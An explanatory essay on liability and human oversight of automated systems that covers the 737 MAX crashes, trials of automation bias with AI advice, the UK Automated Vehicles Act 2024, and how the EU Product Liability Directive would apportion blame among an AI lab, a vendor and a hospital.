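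Because of these untested assumptions about pilots, Boeing rated the fault as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training were. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, found that the mistaken assumptions helped make reliance on a single sensor look acceptable.

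Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but on an easier problem than a faulty sensor would cause. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how they responded. It did not simulate the sensor fault itself, which would also have set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots therefore had one fault to recognise, rather than several alarms with no obvious common cause.

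The US House of Representatives' transport committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result.

Airline pilots could not have learned how MCAS worked from their manuals, because Boeing left it out of the description of the aircraft's systems. Pilots who already flew the older 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. According to the committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions, which gave Boeing a financial reason to avoid that requirement.

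### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew took off in a 737 MAX with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The control column shook throughout the flight and MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The captain cut power to the stabiliser motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

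The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, describing what a faulty sensor could do and telling pilots to use the existing runaway procedure and leave the motor switched off. The order again assumed that pilots would be able to correct the fault. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same fault, talked about the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the nose was already too low, and the captain had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, someone seems to have restored power to the motor. MCAS activated again, and the crash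 killed 157 people.

One crew out of three had recovered. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often pilots would succeed, but they showed that Boeing could not count on success. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

### Who held the evidence about the pilots

Boeing held the certificate for the design and knew how MCAS worked, but others had much of the evidence about how pilots and mechanics would cope with it.

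| Party | What it knew or could have found out | Who needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | MCAS could act on one sensor; a test pilot had responded too slowly | FAA, airlines and pilots |
| Sensor repair firm | How it had calibrated the replacement sensor | Lion Air |
| Crew of the earlier flight | The column shook all the way, and the cutout switches stopped the problem | Mechanics and the next crew |
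| Lion Air | How its pilots had handled emergencies in training | Boeing and the FAA, when they judged the assumptions |

The earlier crew's experience did not reach the people who needed it the next day. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. According to the Indonesian findings, reproduced by the aircraft accident archive BAAA, the maintenance log had no record of the shaking column or the runaway procedure. The faults had begun two days earlier, and the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) quotes the investigators' view that the airline released the aircraft with a "known possible recurring problem".

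The archive's list also shows that Lion Air's training had already revealed weaknesses in how the pilots handled the aircraft, used checklists and worked together. Boeing could not have known about these two pilots when it designed MCAS, but it could have used training records from many airlines to learn how ordinary crews deal with several alarms at once.

The FAA could also have asked for that evidence. The NTSB notes that a 2002 study by the FAA and the industry found no satisfactory way to estimate human error in a new design. Seventeen years later, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It also wanted manufacturers to consider every alarm that could accompany a fault.

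Boeing's fix relied less on pilots. Boeing said in 2019 that MCAS would compare both sensors, activate only once in response to a false reading, and never push harder than pilots could counter with the control column. Boeing also promised updated manuals and training.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, who had limited control over it, while the technology's reputation survives. The title compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly by hand.

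The 737 MAX fits this description only in part. Pilots were blamed after both crashes, but so was Boeing, which agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Ethiopia's final report attributed the second crash to MCAS, but American investigators objected that it had neglected the crew's performance. Both views can be right, since a pilot can make a mistake that the manufacturer should have expected.

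Investigators could examine the design because they had flight recorders and two crashes with the same pattern. If a mechanic follows a wrong answer from an AI assistant, they may have much less evidence. His signature is on the maintenance record, but the vendor may have deleted the answer and the lab may have replaced the model. Investigators could then prove only the mechanic's part in the error.

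### Doctors who received wrong advice

Experiments can show, before anyone is harmed, how well professionals catch a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary reference sources.

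Half the doctors received correct recommendations for all six cases. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. Markers who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice, a gap of 11.6 points, or 14 after statistical adjustment. If the whole unadjusted gap came from the three altered cases, the doctors scored about 23 points lower on those.

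The trial was small and used written cases instead of patients. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice as well as from following bad advice. An older experiment did include such a group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem on which the researchers expected GPT-4 to mislead them. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. The consultants who were first taught how to use the model were at the lower end of that range.

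Today's models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these studies, so reviewers have fewer errors to catch. But reviewers may also be more likely to miss each one, because people check less carefully when a tool is nearly always right.

### What a duty to review can ask of a person

Many rules and contracts tell the user to review an AI system's output. The trials suggest that this duty is poor evidence of safety, even when the users are trained professionals who know the tool makes mistakes. The EU AI Act's requirement for competent human oversight and EASA's lighter treatment of outputs that somebody verifies both depend on how well people check.

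The time needed is the easiest part to examine. If a mechanic needs four minutes to check an answer against the manual, checking 10,000 answers a year takes about 667 hours. If the airline hasn't allowed for those hours, its mechanics can't perform the duty.

A fair duty would therefore specify the check, such as reading the full procedure in the controlled manual, and allow the mechanic time to do it. It would be reasonable to hold him responsible for skipping that check, but not for missing a page that the search never showed him. An airline that plants errors to measure how well its mechanics check answers should share the results with the vendor, which can change how the screen presents an answer. To avoid the flaw in Boeing's simulator tests, the airline should also include the interruptions of a real shift.

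### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility to organisations first. The government must authorise a car before it legally counts as self-driving. To qualify, the car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road or the vehicle, ready to step in. An authorisation covers particular features in particular places and conditions, such as driving on a motorway.

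Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to that standard. According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the review on which the Act is based, this entity could be the carmaker, the software developer or a joint venture. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent.

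Some vehicles will drive with nobody on board who can take over. A licensed operator must oversee these journeys and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act separates this duty from responsibility for the way the car drives, which it gives to a single organisation. One company may fill both roles.

Other vehicles will need somebody in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the self-driving feature is on, this person commits no offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or drives dangerously. The protection can also cover the moments after they take back control, if the car has left them in a situation from which a careful and competent driver could not have recovered.

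The review justifies this immunity with research showing that people find it harder to watch a task passively than to do it, and that they can't respond well to a sudden danger once their attention has wandered. The Law Commissions concluded that the law should not tell people they may stop watching and then punish them for failing to notice something. They also wanted carmakers to have a commercial reason to build cars that are safe without a human monitor.

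For the same reason, the Law Commissions rejected exceptions found in other countries' laws. German law expects the user to respond to "obvious circumstances", and French law expects the user to respond to emergency vehicles. But a person listening to loud music may not hear a siren, and even attentive drivers often fail to control a car after a tyre bursts.

### What the user still answers for

The user-in-charge keeps some duties, and most of them concern things that person can see, do or know.

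| The user can still be liable for | What the user can be expected to know |
|---|---|
| Being unlicensed or over the alcohol limit | Their own licence and condition |
| Turning the feature on when the car is obviously dangerous to use that way | Visible damage or a bad load |
| Bad driving after the car has asked them to take over and the time has run out | The car's warning |
| Leaving the car parked illegally | Where they left it |
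| An unpaid toll | The route and the charge |
| Bad driving after deliberately tampering so that the feature works where it should not | Their own act, or another person's if they knew of it |

The third row needs the most care. A car can issue a "transition demand", which tells the user to take control within a set time. The user must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to take control, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. If the user does nothing, the car must deal with that safely too. If it fails to, the user may keep the immunity.

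Nobody yet knows how much time people need to resume driving safely. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes ten seconds as an informal international benchmark. That is the minimum in a United Nations rule for systems that keep a car in its lane, and a car at 70 miles an hour covers about 313 metres in that time. The Act sets no figure, and the department was still asking for evidence on how well people resume driving. The Law Commissions wanted the company to justify the time it had chosen and the regulator to evaluate that justification.

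A fallback makes that figure much less critical. Suppose cars issue 100,000 demands a year and users miss 2% of them. Without a fallback, 2,000 cars end up with nobody in control. With a fallback that stops the car safely 99.9% of the time, only two do. If users turn out to miss 6% of demands, the numbers rise to 6,000 and six. Boeing's design had no comparable protection against a slow pilot.

A user who relies on the immunity in court must prove that the feature was on at the time and, in most cases, that no transition period had run out. The proof will usually be in the car's data, which the company is likely to control. The UN rule requires a record of when the system turns on or off and when it issues a demand, but not of where the car was. The Law Commissions recommended adding the location, and warned that current systems may not register a collision with a pedestrian. Without good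 records, a user who is entitled to the immunity could be unable to prove it.

### Withholding safety information

The government can judge a self-driving car only with the company's help, so the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it a crime for a responsible company or licensed operator to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to fail to supply safety information that a rule or notice requires. This also applies to companies still seeking approval. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

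A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Regulations may require the company to name a person responsible for the information, and that person is also liable unless they can show the same care. Senior managers are liable if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

A rule like this would have fit the test pilot's ten-second response, because that result would have changed a reasonable observer's view of the aircraft's safety. But Boeing would have had to disclose it only if a rule or notice required that kind of result, or if omitting it made Boeing's other statements misleading. The wording of the information requirements will therefore matter as much as the length of the prison sentence.

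The main offences also apply only to the regulated companies. If a carmaker takes responsibility for a vehicle that runs on another firm's driving software, the software firm has no general duty to report what it knows. The software firm commits an offence if it destroys or alters required information to keep it from the government. Otherwise, the carmaker has to secure the firm's help by contract, which is flow-down again, though the carmaker has a strong reason to insist because its managers could go to prison.

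### Not yet in force

None of this has been tested on British roads. The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Lightwood (2026), a minister, announced a draft on 17 June in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* and said the final version would go to Parliament in 2027. CMS reports in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the consultation closed on 9 September, and expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The official text of *Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Section 24* marks the main information offence as "prospective", meaning it is not yet in force.

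In December 2026 nobody in Britain has the user's immunity, because no car has the authorisation that immunity requires. Passenger services could start sooner under a separate permit scheme. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that companies were testing vehicles in London and hoped to carry passengers before the end of the year. The national government issues the permits, but Transport for London must consent. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's streets.

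| | 737 MAX as first certified | Automated Vehicles Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the user has to do | Recognise an unexplained fault and choose the right procedure | Respond to a clear demand |
| If the user is too slow | The aircraft may crash | The car must deal with it safely |
| Evidence about the user's response | Simulator tests without the accompanying alarms | Standards still undecided |
| Results so far | Two crashes in under five months | None |

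The Act looks better designed, but requiring a safe fallback is easier than building one. If the user doesn't take over, a car can stop in its lane, but on a busy motorway that may create another danger.

### Products with no clear handover

Few AI products have a switch like the one that hands control to a self-driving car. A mechanic using an AI assistant reads its answer, remembers a similar fault, checks one page of the manual and decides. The assistant doesn't take over the judgement at any particular moment, so a law could not easily say when the mechanic's responsibility stops. Similarly, a doctor may be partly persuaded by an AI's diagnosis without noticing.

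This is a serious objection to copying the Act, though driving has no natural boundary either. The Law Commissions acknowledged that automation is technically a continuum and that a very good driver-assistance feature may look much like a self-driving one. Lawmakers drew the line because people need to know whether they have to pay attention. An aviation authority could draw a line by type of question. It might let mechanics rely on the assistant for torque values once the vendor had shown that those answers were reliable enough, but require a full check of the manual for removal procedures. When the assistant could not find a procedure, it would have to tell the mechanic, much as a car issues a transition demand. In the antenna example, the assistant invented a procedure instead, and under this rule the vendor would be responsible for that.

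Relieving the mechanic of checking would require a much better assistant. In the earlier invented example, mechanics who caught 80% of the errors let about 99 through in 10,000 answers. To match that without their checks, the assistant's error rate would have to fall from 4.9% to about 1%. But if mechanics catch only 40%, about 296 errors already get through, and an unchecked assistant would match that with an error rate of 3%. An airline that overestimates how many errors its mechanics catch will therefore also overestimate how many more would get through if they stopped checking.

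The offences for misleading a regulator don't require a handover point. A law could punish a vendor that told an aviation authority that mechanics catch 80% of errors when its own trial had found 40%. A vendor that never ran a trial would have no result to misreport, so the law would also have to require a trial. The British Act allows for this, because its regulations can specify what information companies must collect as well as what they must share.

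## The EU Product Liability Directive: shared liability and orders to disclose

A duty to test or report only helps if lawmakers gave it to the right firm before anything went wrong. Under liability law, a court decides after an injury which firms must pay, whether or not they ever needed a certificate. The maker of a sepsis alert may have had no duty to describe it to anyone, but could still owe compensation to a patient harmed because the alert failed. Firms that expect such claims have a reason to do safety work that no regulator assigned to them.

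The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), now Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful, so the injured person must prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

### Which products, and in which countries

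The directive applies to products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this date by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. A software update can be a substantial modification, so a new model from a lab might bring an old hospital tool under the directive. As with the AI Act, it is unclear which model changes would count.

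A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, as of late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Some countries have acted since then. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that it passed the law that week. Austria finished consulting on its draft on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally can't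 use the directive itself against a private company and would have to sue under existing national law.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet, and its developer is a manufacturer. The lab's model is a component of the vendor's tool. If a defect in the model makes the tool defective, an injured person can claim from both firms. If the lab is outside the EU, she can also claim from the model's importer or the lab's authorised representative in the EU.

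The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a vendor builds a model supplied this way into its product, the vendor rather than the model's developer is liable for the model's defects. A vendor that chooses such a model to keep control of updates may therefore have nobody to share the liability with.

Information does not count as a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a case under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper with inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. A vendor would probably struggle to argue that its tool's wrong answer is also just information, because the directive treats AI systems as software that can cause damage "through its execution", and the tool produces the answer by running. No court has ruled on the point under the new directive.

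A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, so a vendor can't avoid liability just by telling doctors to check every answer. If a doctor's mistake contributes to the harm, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. A court may reduce that amount only if the patient, or someone she is responsible for, was also at fault.

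When several firms are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, so the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them. The firm that pays can then claim shares from the others (recourse). This lets a court award a patient compensation without first deciding which firm was the cheapest cost avoider. If one firm is insolvent, the loss falls on the other liable firms instead of the patient. Contracts between the firms can't reduce what the patient receives. A lab that forbids medical use in its terms may still be liable, although the restriction could affect which uses a court considers foreseeable.

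### Orders to disclose evidence

An injured person rarely knows how an AI tool works, so the directive gives her a way to get evidence from the firms she sues. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document or attend a hearing. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an easily understood form.

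According to the directive's introduction, this evidence can include documents the defendant must create by compiling what it already has. A vendor might have to search its logs and list every answer its tool gave to similar questions. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that countries are applying this differently. Denmark's draft expressly allows orders for newly compiled documents. Finland's approach limits orders to how the defendant presents existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing.

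In some situations the court must presume part of the claimant's case, and the defendant then has to disprove it.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
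| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The first presumption gives labs a reason to disclose evidence, because a lab that ignores a disclosure order may lose the case. The FDA, by contrast, can only invite a lab to file evidence about its model. Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* points out that nobody knows yet whether courts will apply the presumption to minor failures to disclose as well as to missing key documents.

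The last presumption applies to technically complex cases, and the directive names machine learning as one source of complexity. The claimant has to argue that proof is too difficult, but she doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that a defect caused her injury. She would lose in a court that normally requires a high degree of probability, but 70% should be enough to show that the link is likely, as this presumption requires. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption easier to use, and that it's unclear whether the directive permits such wording.

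### Later updates and other defences

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence is not available if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Control includes updates from another firm that the manufacturer authorised or consented to. A vendor that lets a lab replace the model behind its tool has probably consented, so it could be liable for an update it didn't know about. The vendor therefore has a reason to insist on a dated version of the model and test each new version before switching.

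A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is due to the product's design, or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. For example, a vendor's software might cut long passages short and remove a safety warning before the text reaches the model. The lab could then argue that the vendor's design caused the defect. This defence would be much harder to use if the model received the warning and left it out of the answer. The vendor's logs would show which of these happened, so the lab might need them to defend itself.

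A firm can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the firm itself knew. Countries may restrict this defence. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries, including Germany, that have kept it, some with exceptions. Finland's draft law leaves it out.

This removes most of the lab's incentive not to test. In the earlier example, a $20,000 test had a 30% chance of revealing a fault that would cost the lab $50,000 to fix. If the fault would injure patients and the lab would have to pay their losses of $200,000, not testing now costs the lab an average of 30% × $200,000 = $60,000. Testing and fixing any fault found costs an average of $20,000 + 30% × $50,000 = $35,000, so the lab runs the test.

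### A patient's claim

Suppose a hospital buys a tool in 2027 that answers doctors' questions from the hospital's own treatment protocols. The vendor wrote the search software, and a lab supplies the language model. In March 2028 the hospital adopts a new protocol for gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage hearing, but leaves the old one in the tool's document store. In June a doctor asks for the dose for a patient with weak kidneys. The tool finds the old protocol and gives its standard dose, but omits the protocol's date and a footnote that says to reduce the dose for patients like her. The doctor follows the answer, and the patient loses part of her hearing, with losses of €400,000.

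| Party | Can she sue it under the directive? | What it would have to disclose | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes, as the tool's manufacturer | Search logs, index dates, prompts, test results, similar complaints | The tool accurately repeated what the hospital supplied |
| Lab | Yes, if the model was defective and made the tool defective | Dates of model changes, known failures, tests of whether the model drops warnings | The vendor's design caused the omission |
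| Hospital | Normally no | Nothing under the directive, but national law may require its records | It used the tool and did not make it |
| Doctor | No | Nothing under the directive | Not needed under the directive |

The patient should probably sue both the vendor and the lab, because the directive's disclosure orders bind only defendants. If she sued the vendor alone, national law would decide whether she could get the lab's test results. She can start with her medical records, an expert's opinion that the dose was too high, and a copy of the answer if the doctor kept one.

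The vendor's logs should then show whether the footnote reached the model. If it did, she has a good case that the model was defective. She also has a case against the vendor, because it is foreseeable that hospitals will sometimes forget to remove old protocols, and a tool that hides their dates makes the mistake harder to notice. If the court finds a defect, and hearing loss is typical of the overdoses such a defect produces, the court can presume that the defect caused her injury.

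If the vendor refuses to hand over its logs, the court presumes the tool was defective. The patient's case against the lab is then harder, because the tool's defect may not have come from the model. She may have to rely on the presumption for complex cases and show that a defect in the model is likely. But she can still collect the full €400,000 from the vendor.

The hospital falls outside the directive because it uses the tool to provide a service, and the protocol it supplied is information. It would count as a manufacturer if it had developed the tool for its own use, or had substantially modified the tool without the vendor's consent and put it back into service. Uploading a protocol would hardly count as a substantial modification, since the vendor built the tool to accept protocols. The patient can still sue the hospital under national law for failing to take proper care, but she has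 no right to the directive's disclosure orders and presumptions in that claim. The directive therefore helps her least against the hospital, which held the most obvious evidence, the date the new protocol took effect.

### Who ends up paying

Suppose the vendor pays the whole €400,000, and a court later finds the vendor 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the lab 20%. How much the vendor recovers depends on its contracts and national law, because the directive's right of recourse covers only firms liable under the directive, and the hospital is not one of them.

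| Situation | From the lab | From the hospital | Vendor's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recourse against both | €80,000 | €120,000 | €200,000 |
| The lab's terms limit its liability to the vendor to €10,000 | €10,000 | €120,000 | €270,000 |
| The limit applies, and the vendor has no claim against the hospital | €10,000 | €0 | €390,000 |

In the last case, a firm that was half responsible pays 97.5% of the loss. The patient is equally well off in all three cases, but the lab has little reason to improve its model and the hospital has no reason to remove old protocols.

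The directive lets a small software supplier protect itself from recourse by getting the manufacturer that uses its component to agree not to claim the money back. This suits a three-person company that sells code to a large manufacturer, but in an AI supply chain the component maker is often a large lab and the manufacturer a small vendor. The directive leaves it to national law whether a large lab can get the same promise. According to Freeman and colleagues, the German and Slovak drafts omit the small-firm rule, and the German government considers it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already covers such agreements.

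Reed Smith advises companies to review the recourse clauses in their supply contracts and to make sure the contracts give them the information they would need to defend a claim. A small vendor may struggle to get recourse or this information from a lab. It will probably find the hospital easier to negotiate with, and could require its staff to remove each old protocol on the day a new one takes effect.

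### Fault, strict liability and the withdrawn directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more of the supply chain. According to EUbusiness, it would have applied to claims against anyone whose fault influenced an AI system that caused damage. The hospital's old protocol would arguably count as such a fault. The proposal covered any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination, and included similar disclosure orders and presumptions. Companies could have brought claims under it too. However, the *EU AI Liability Directive* left the division of liability between several wrongdoers to national law, so it wouldn't have settled the vendor's dispute with the lab and the hospital.

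The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) about the gaps this left and the case for a new law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is divided on the idea, and that even the centrist parties that usually support the Commission's president disagree.

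In a 2025 report for Mozilla, the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila considers which type of liability should apply across the AI supply chain, how firms should share it, and how to deal with evidence that only some of them hold. The report proposes fault-based liability as the default, so each firm would share responsibility if someone could show that it was at fault. The law would ease the burden of proof and improve access to evidence, and courts and regulators would apply stricter liability in some cases.

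In the gentamicin case, this approach would cover the hospital, which plainly should have removed the old protocol. But if the lab had tested its model carefully and the model still dropped the footnote, the lab would not be at fault. The patient could then claim only against the vendor or the hospital, and if neither had been careless, she would get nothing. The directive avoids that result for defective products, but it doesn't cover the hospital. A patient is best protected if she can use both kinds of claim, with the same access to evidence for each.

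*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on existing law on suppliers of raw materials and components. It proposes that courts consider each firm's expertise, its contribution to the harm, whether it should have foreseen the particular use, the setting in which the system was used, and the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient. In the case of the dropped footnote, a court would hold the lab more responsible for its expertise, and the vendor more responsible for foreseeing the use, because it knew that doctors would ask about doses. These factors could help a court divide the €400,000 between the firms, a question the directive leaves to national law. But they would be a poor test of whether the patient gets paid, because she would have to argue about each firm's role before receiving anything.

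Faegre Drinker, a law firm that advises companies, warns in *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) that differences between the national laws, including over how much defendants must disclose, may lead to forum shopping, in which claimants sue in the country whose rules suit them best. Taylor Wessing, another such firm, says that makers of complex products will find a presumption of defect hard to disprove.

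A lab that tested its model and kept the results is in a reasonable position to disprove a presumption about the model. The vendor is in a weaker position because it may have to show that a model it can't examine was not defective. The directive doesn't help the vendor get the lab's evidence, even when both are defendants, because it lets courts order disclosure only between a claimant and a defendant.

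### Losses that never reach the firm

Liability affects a firm's choices only as far as the firm expects to pay for the harm it causes. In the testing example, the lab compared $35,000 for testing and fixing with an expected bill of $60,000. If patients recover only half of their losses from the lab, the expected bill falls to $30,000 and the lab skips the test. The test is worthwhile for the lab only if it has to pay more than about 58% of the losses.

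That share is smaller because some injured people never learn that an AI tool was involved, and others do not sue. The directive also excludes many kinds of loss, including several from the earlier examples.

| Loss | Can the person or firm claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A passenger's injury after a mechanic follows a defective assistant's wrong answer | Yes |
| Damage to the airline's aircraft | No, because only people can claim, and the aircraft is used only for business |
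| The airline's lost income while the aircraft is out of service | No |
| A job lost because a hiring tool discriminated | No, though discrimination law may help |
| A patient's lost earnings after an injury | Yes |
| A patient's pain and suffering | If national law allows it |

A disclosure order covers only evidence that the defendant still has, so a vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days may have nothing to hand over when a patient sues a year later. If the law required the product to be able to keep logs and the product couldn't, the court presumes a defect. But the AI Act's logging rules do not apply yet, and they probably won't cover many workplace assistants. A patient without logs could still use the presumption for complex cases, but she would need other evidence that a defect was likely.

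Even complete technical logs may not be enough to establish liability when AI agents from several organisations are involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can prove that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes its own registration system to fix this, and courts have traced responsibility through complicated businesses before. Still, a patient has only three years to start a claim from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and whom she could sue. Her right also normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.

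Courts will take years to clarify the rules. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss expects a wait because the rules apply only to new products. Someone has to buy such a product, suffer harm and bring a case first. Until then, a vendor negotiating with a lab will have to guess how a court would treat a model that drops a footnote.
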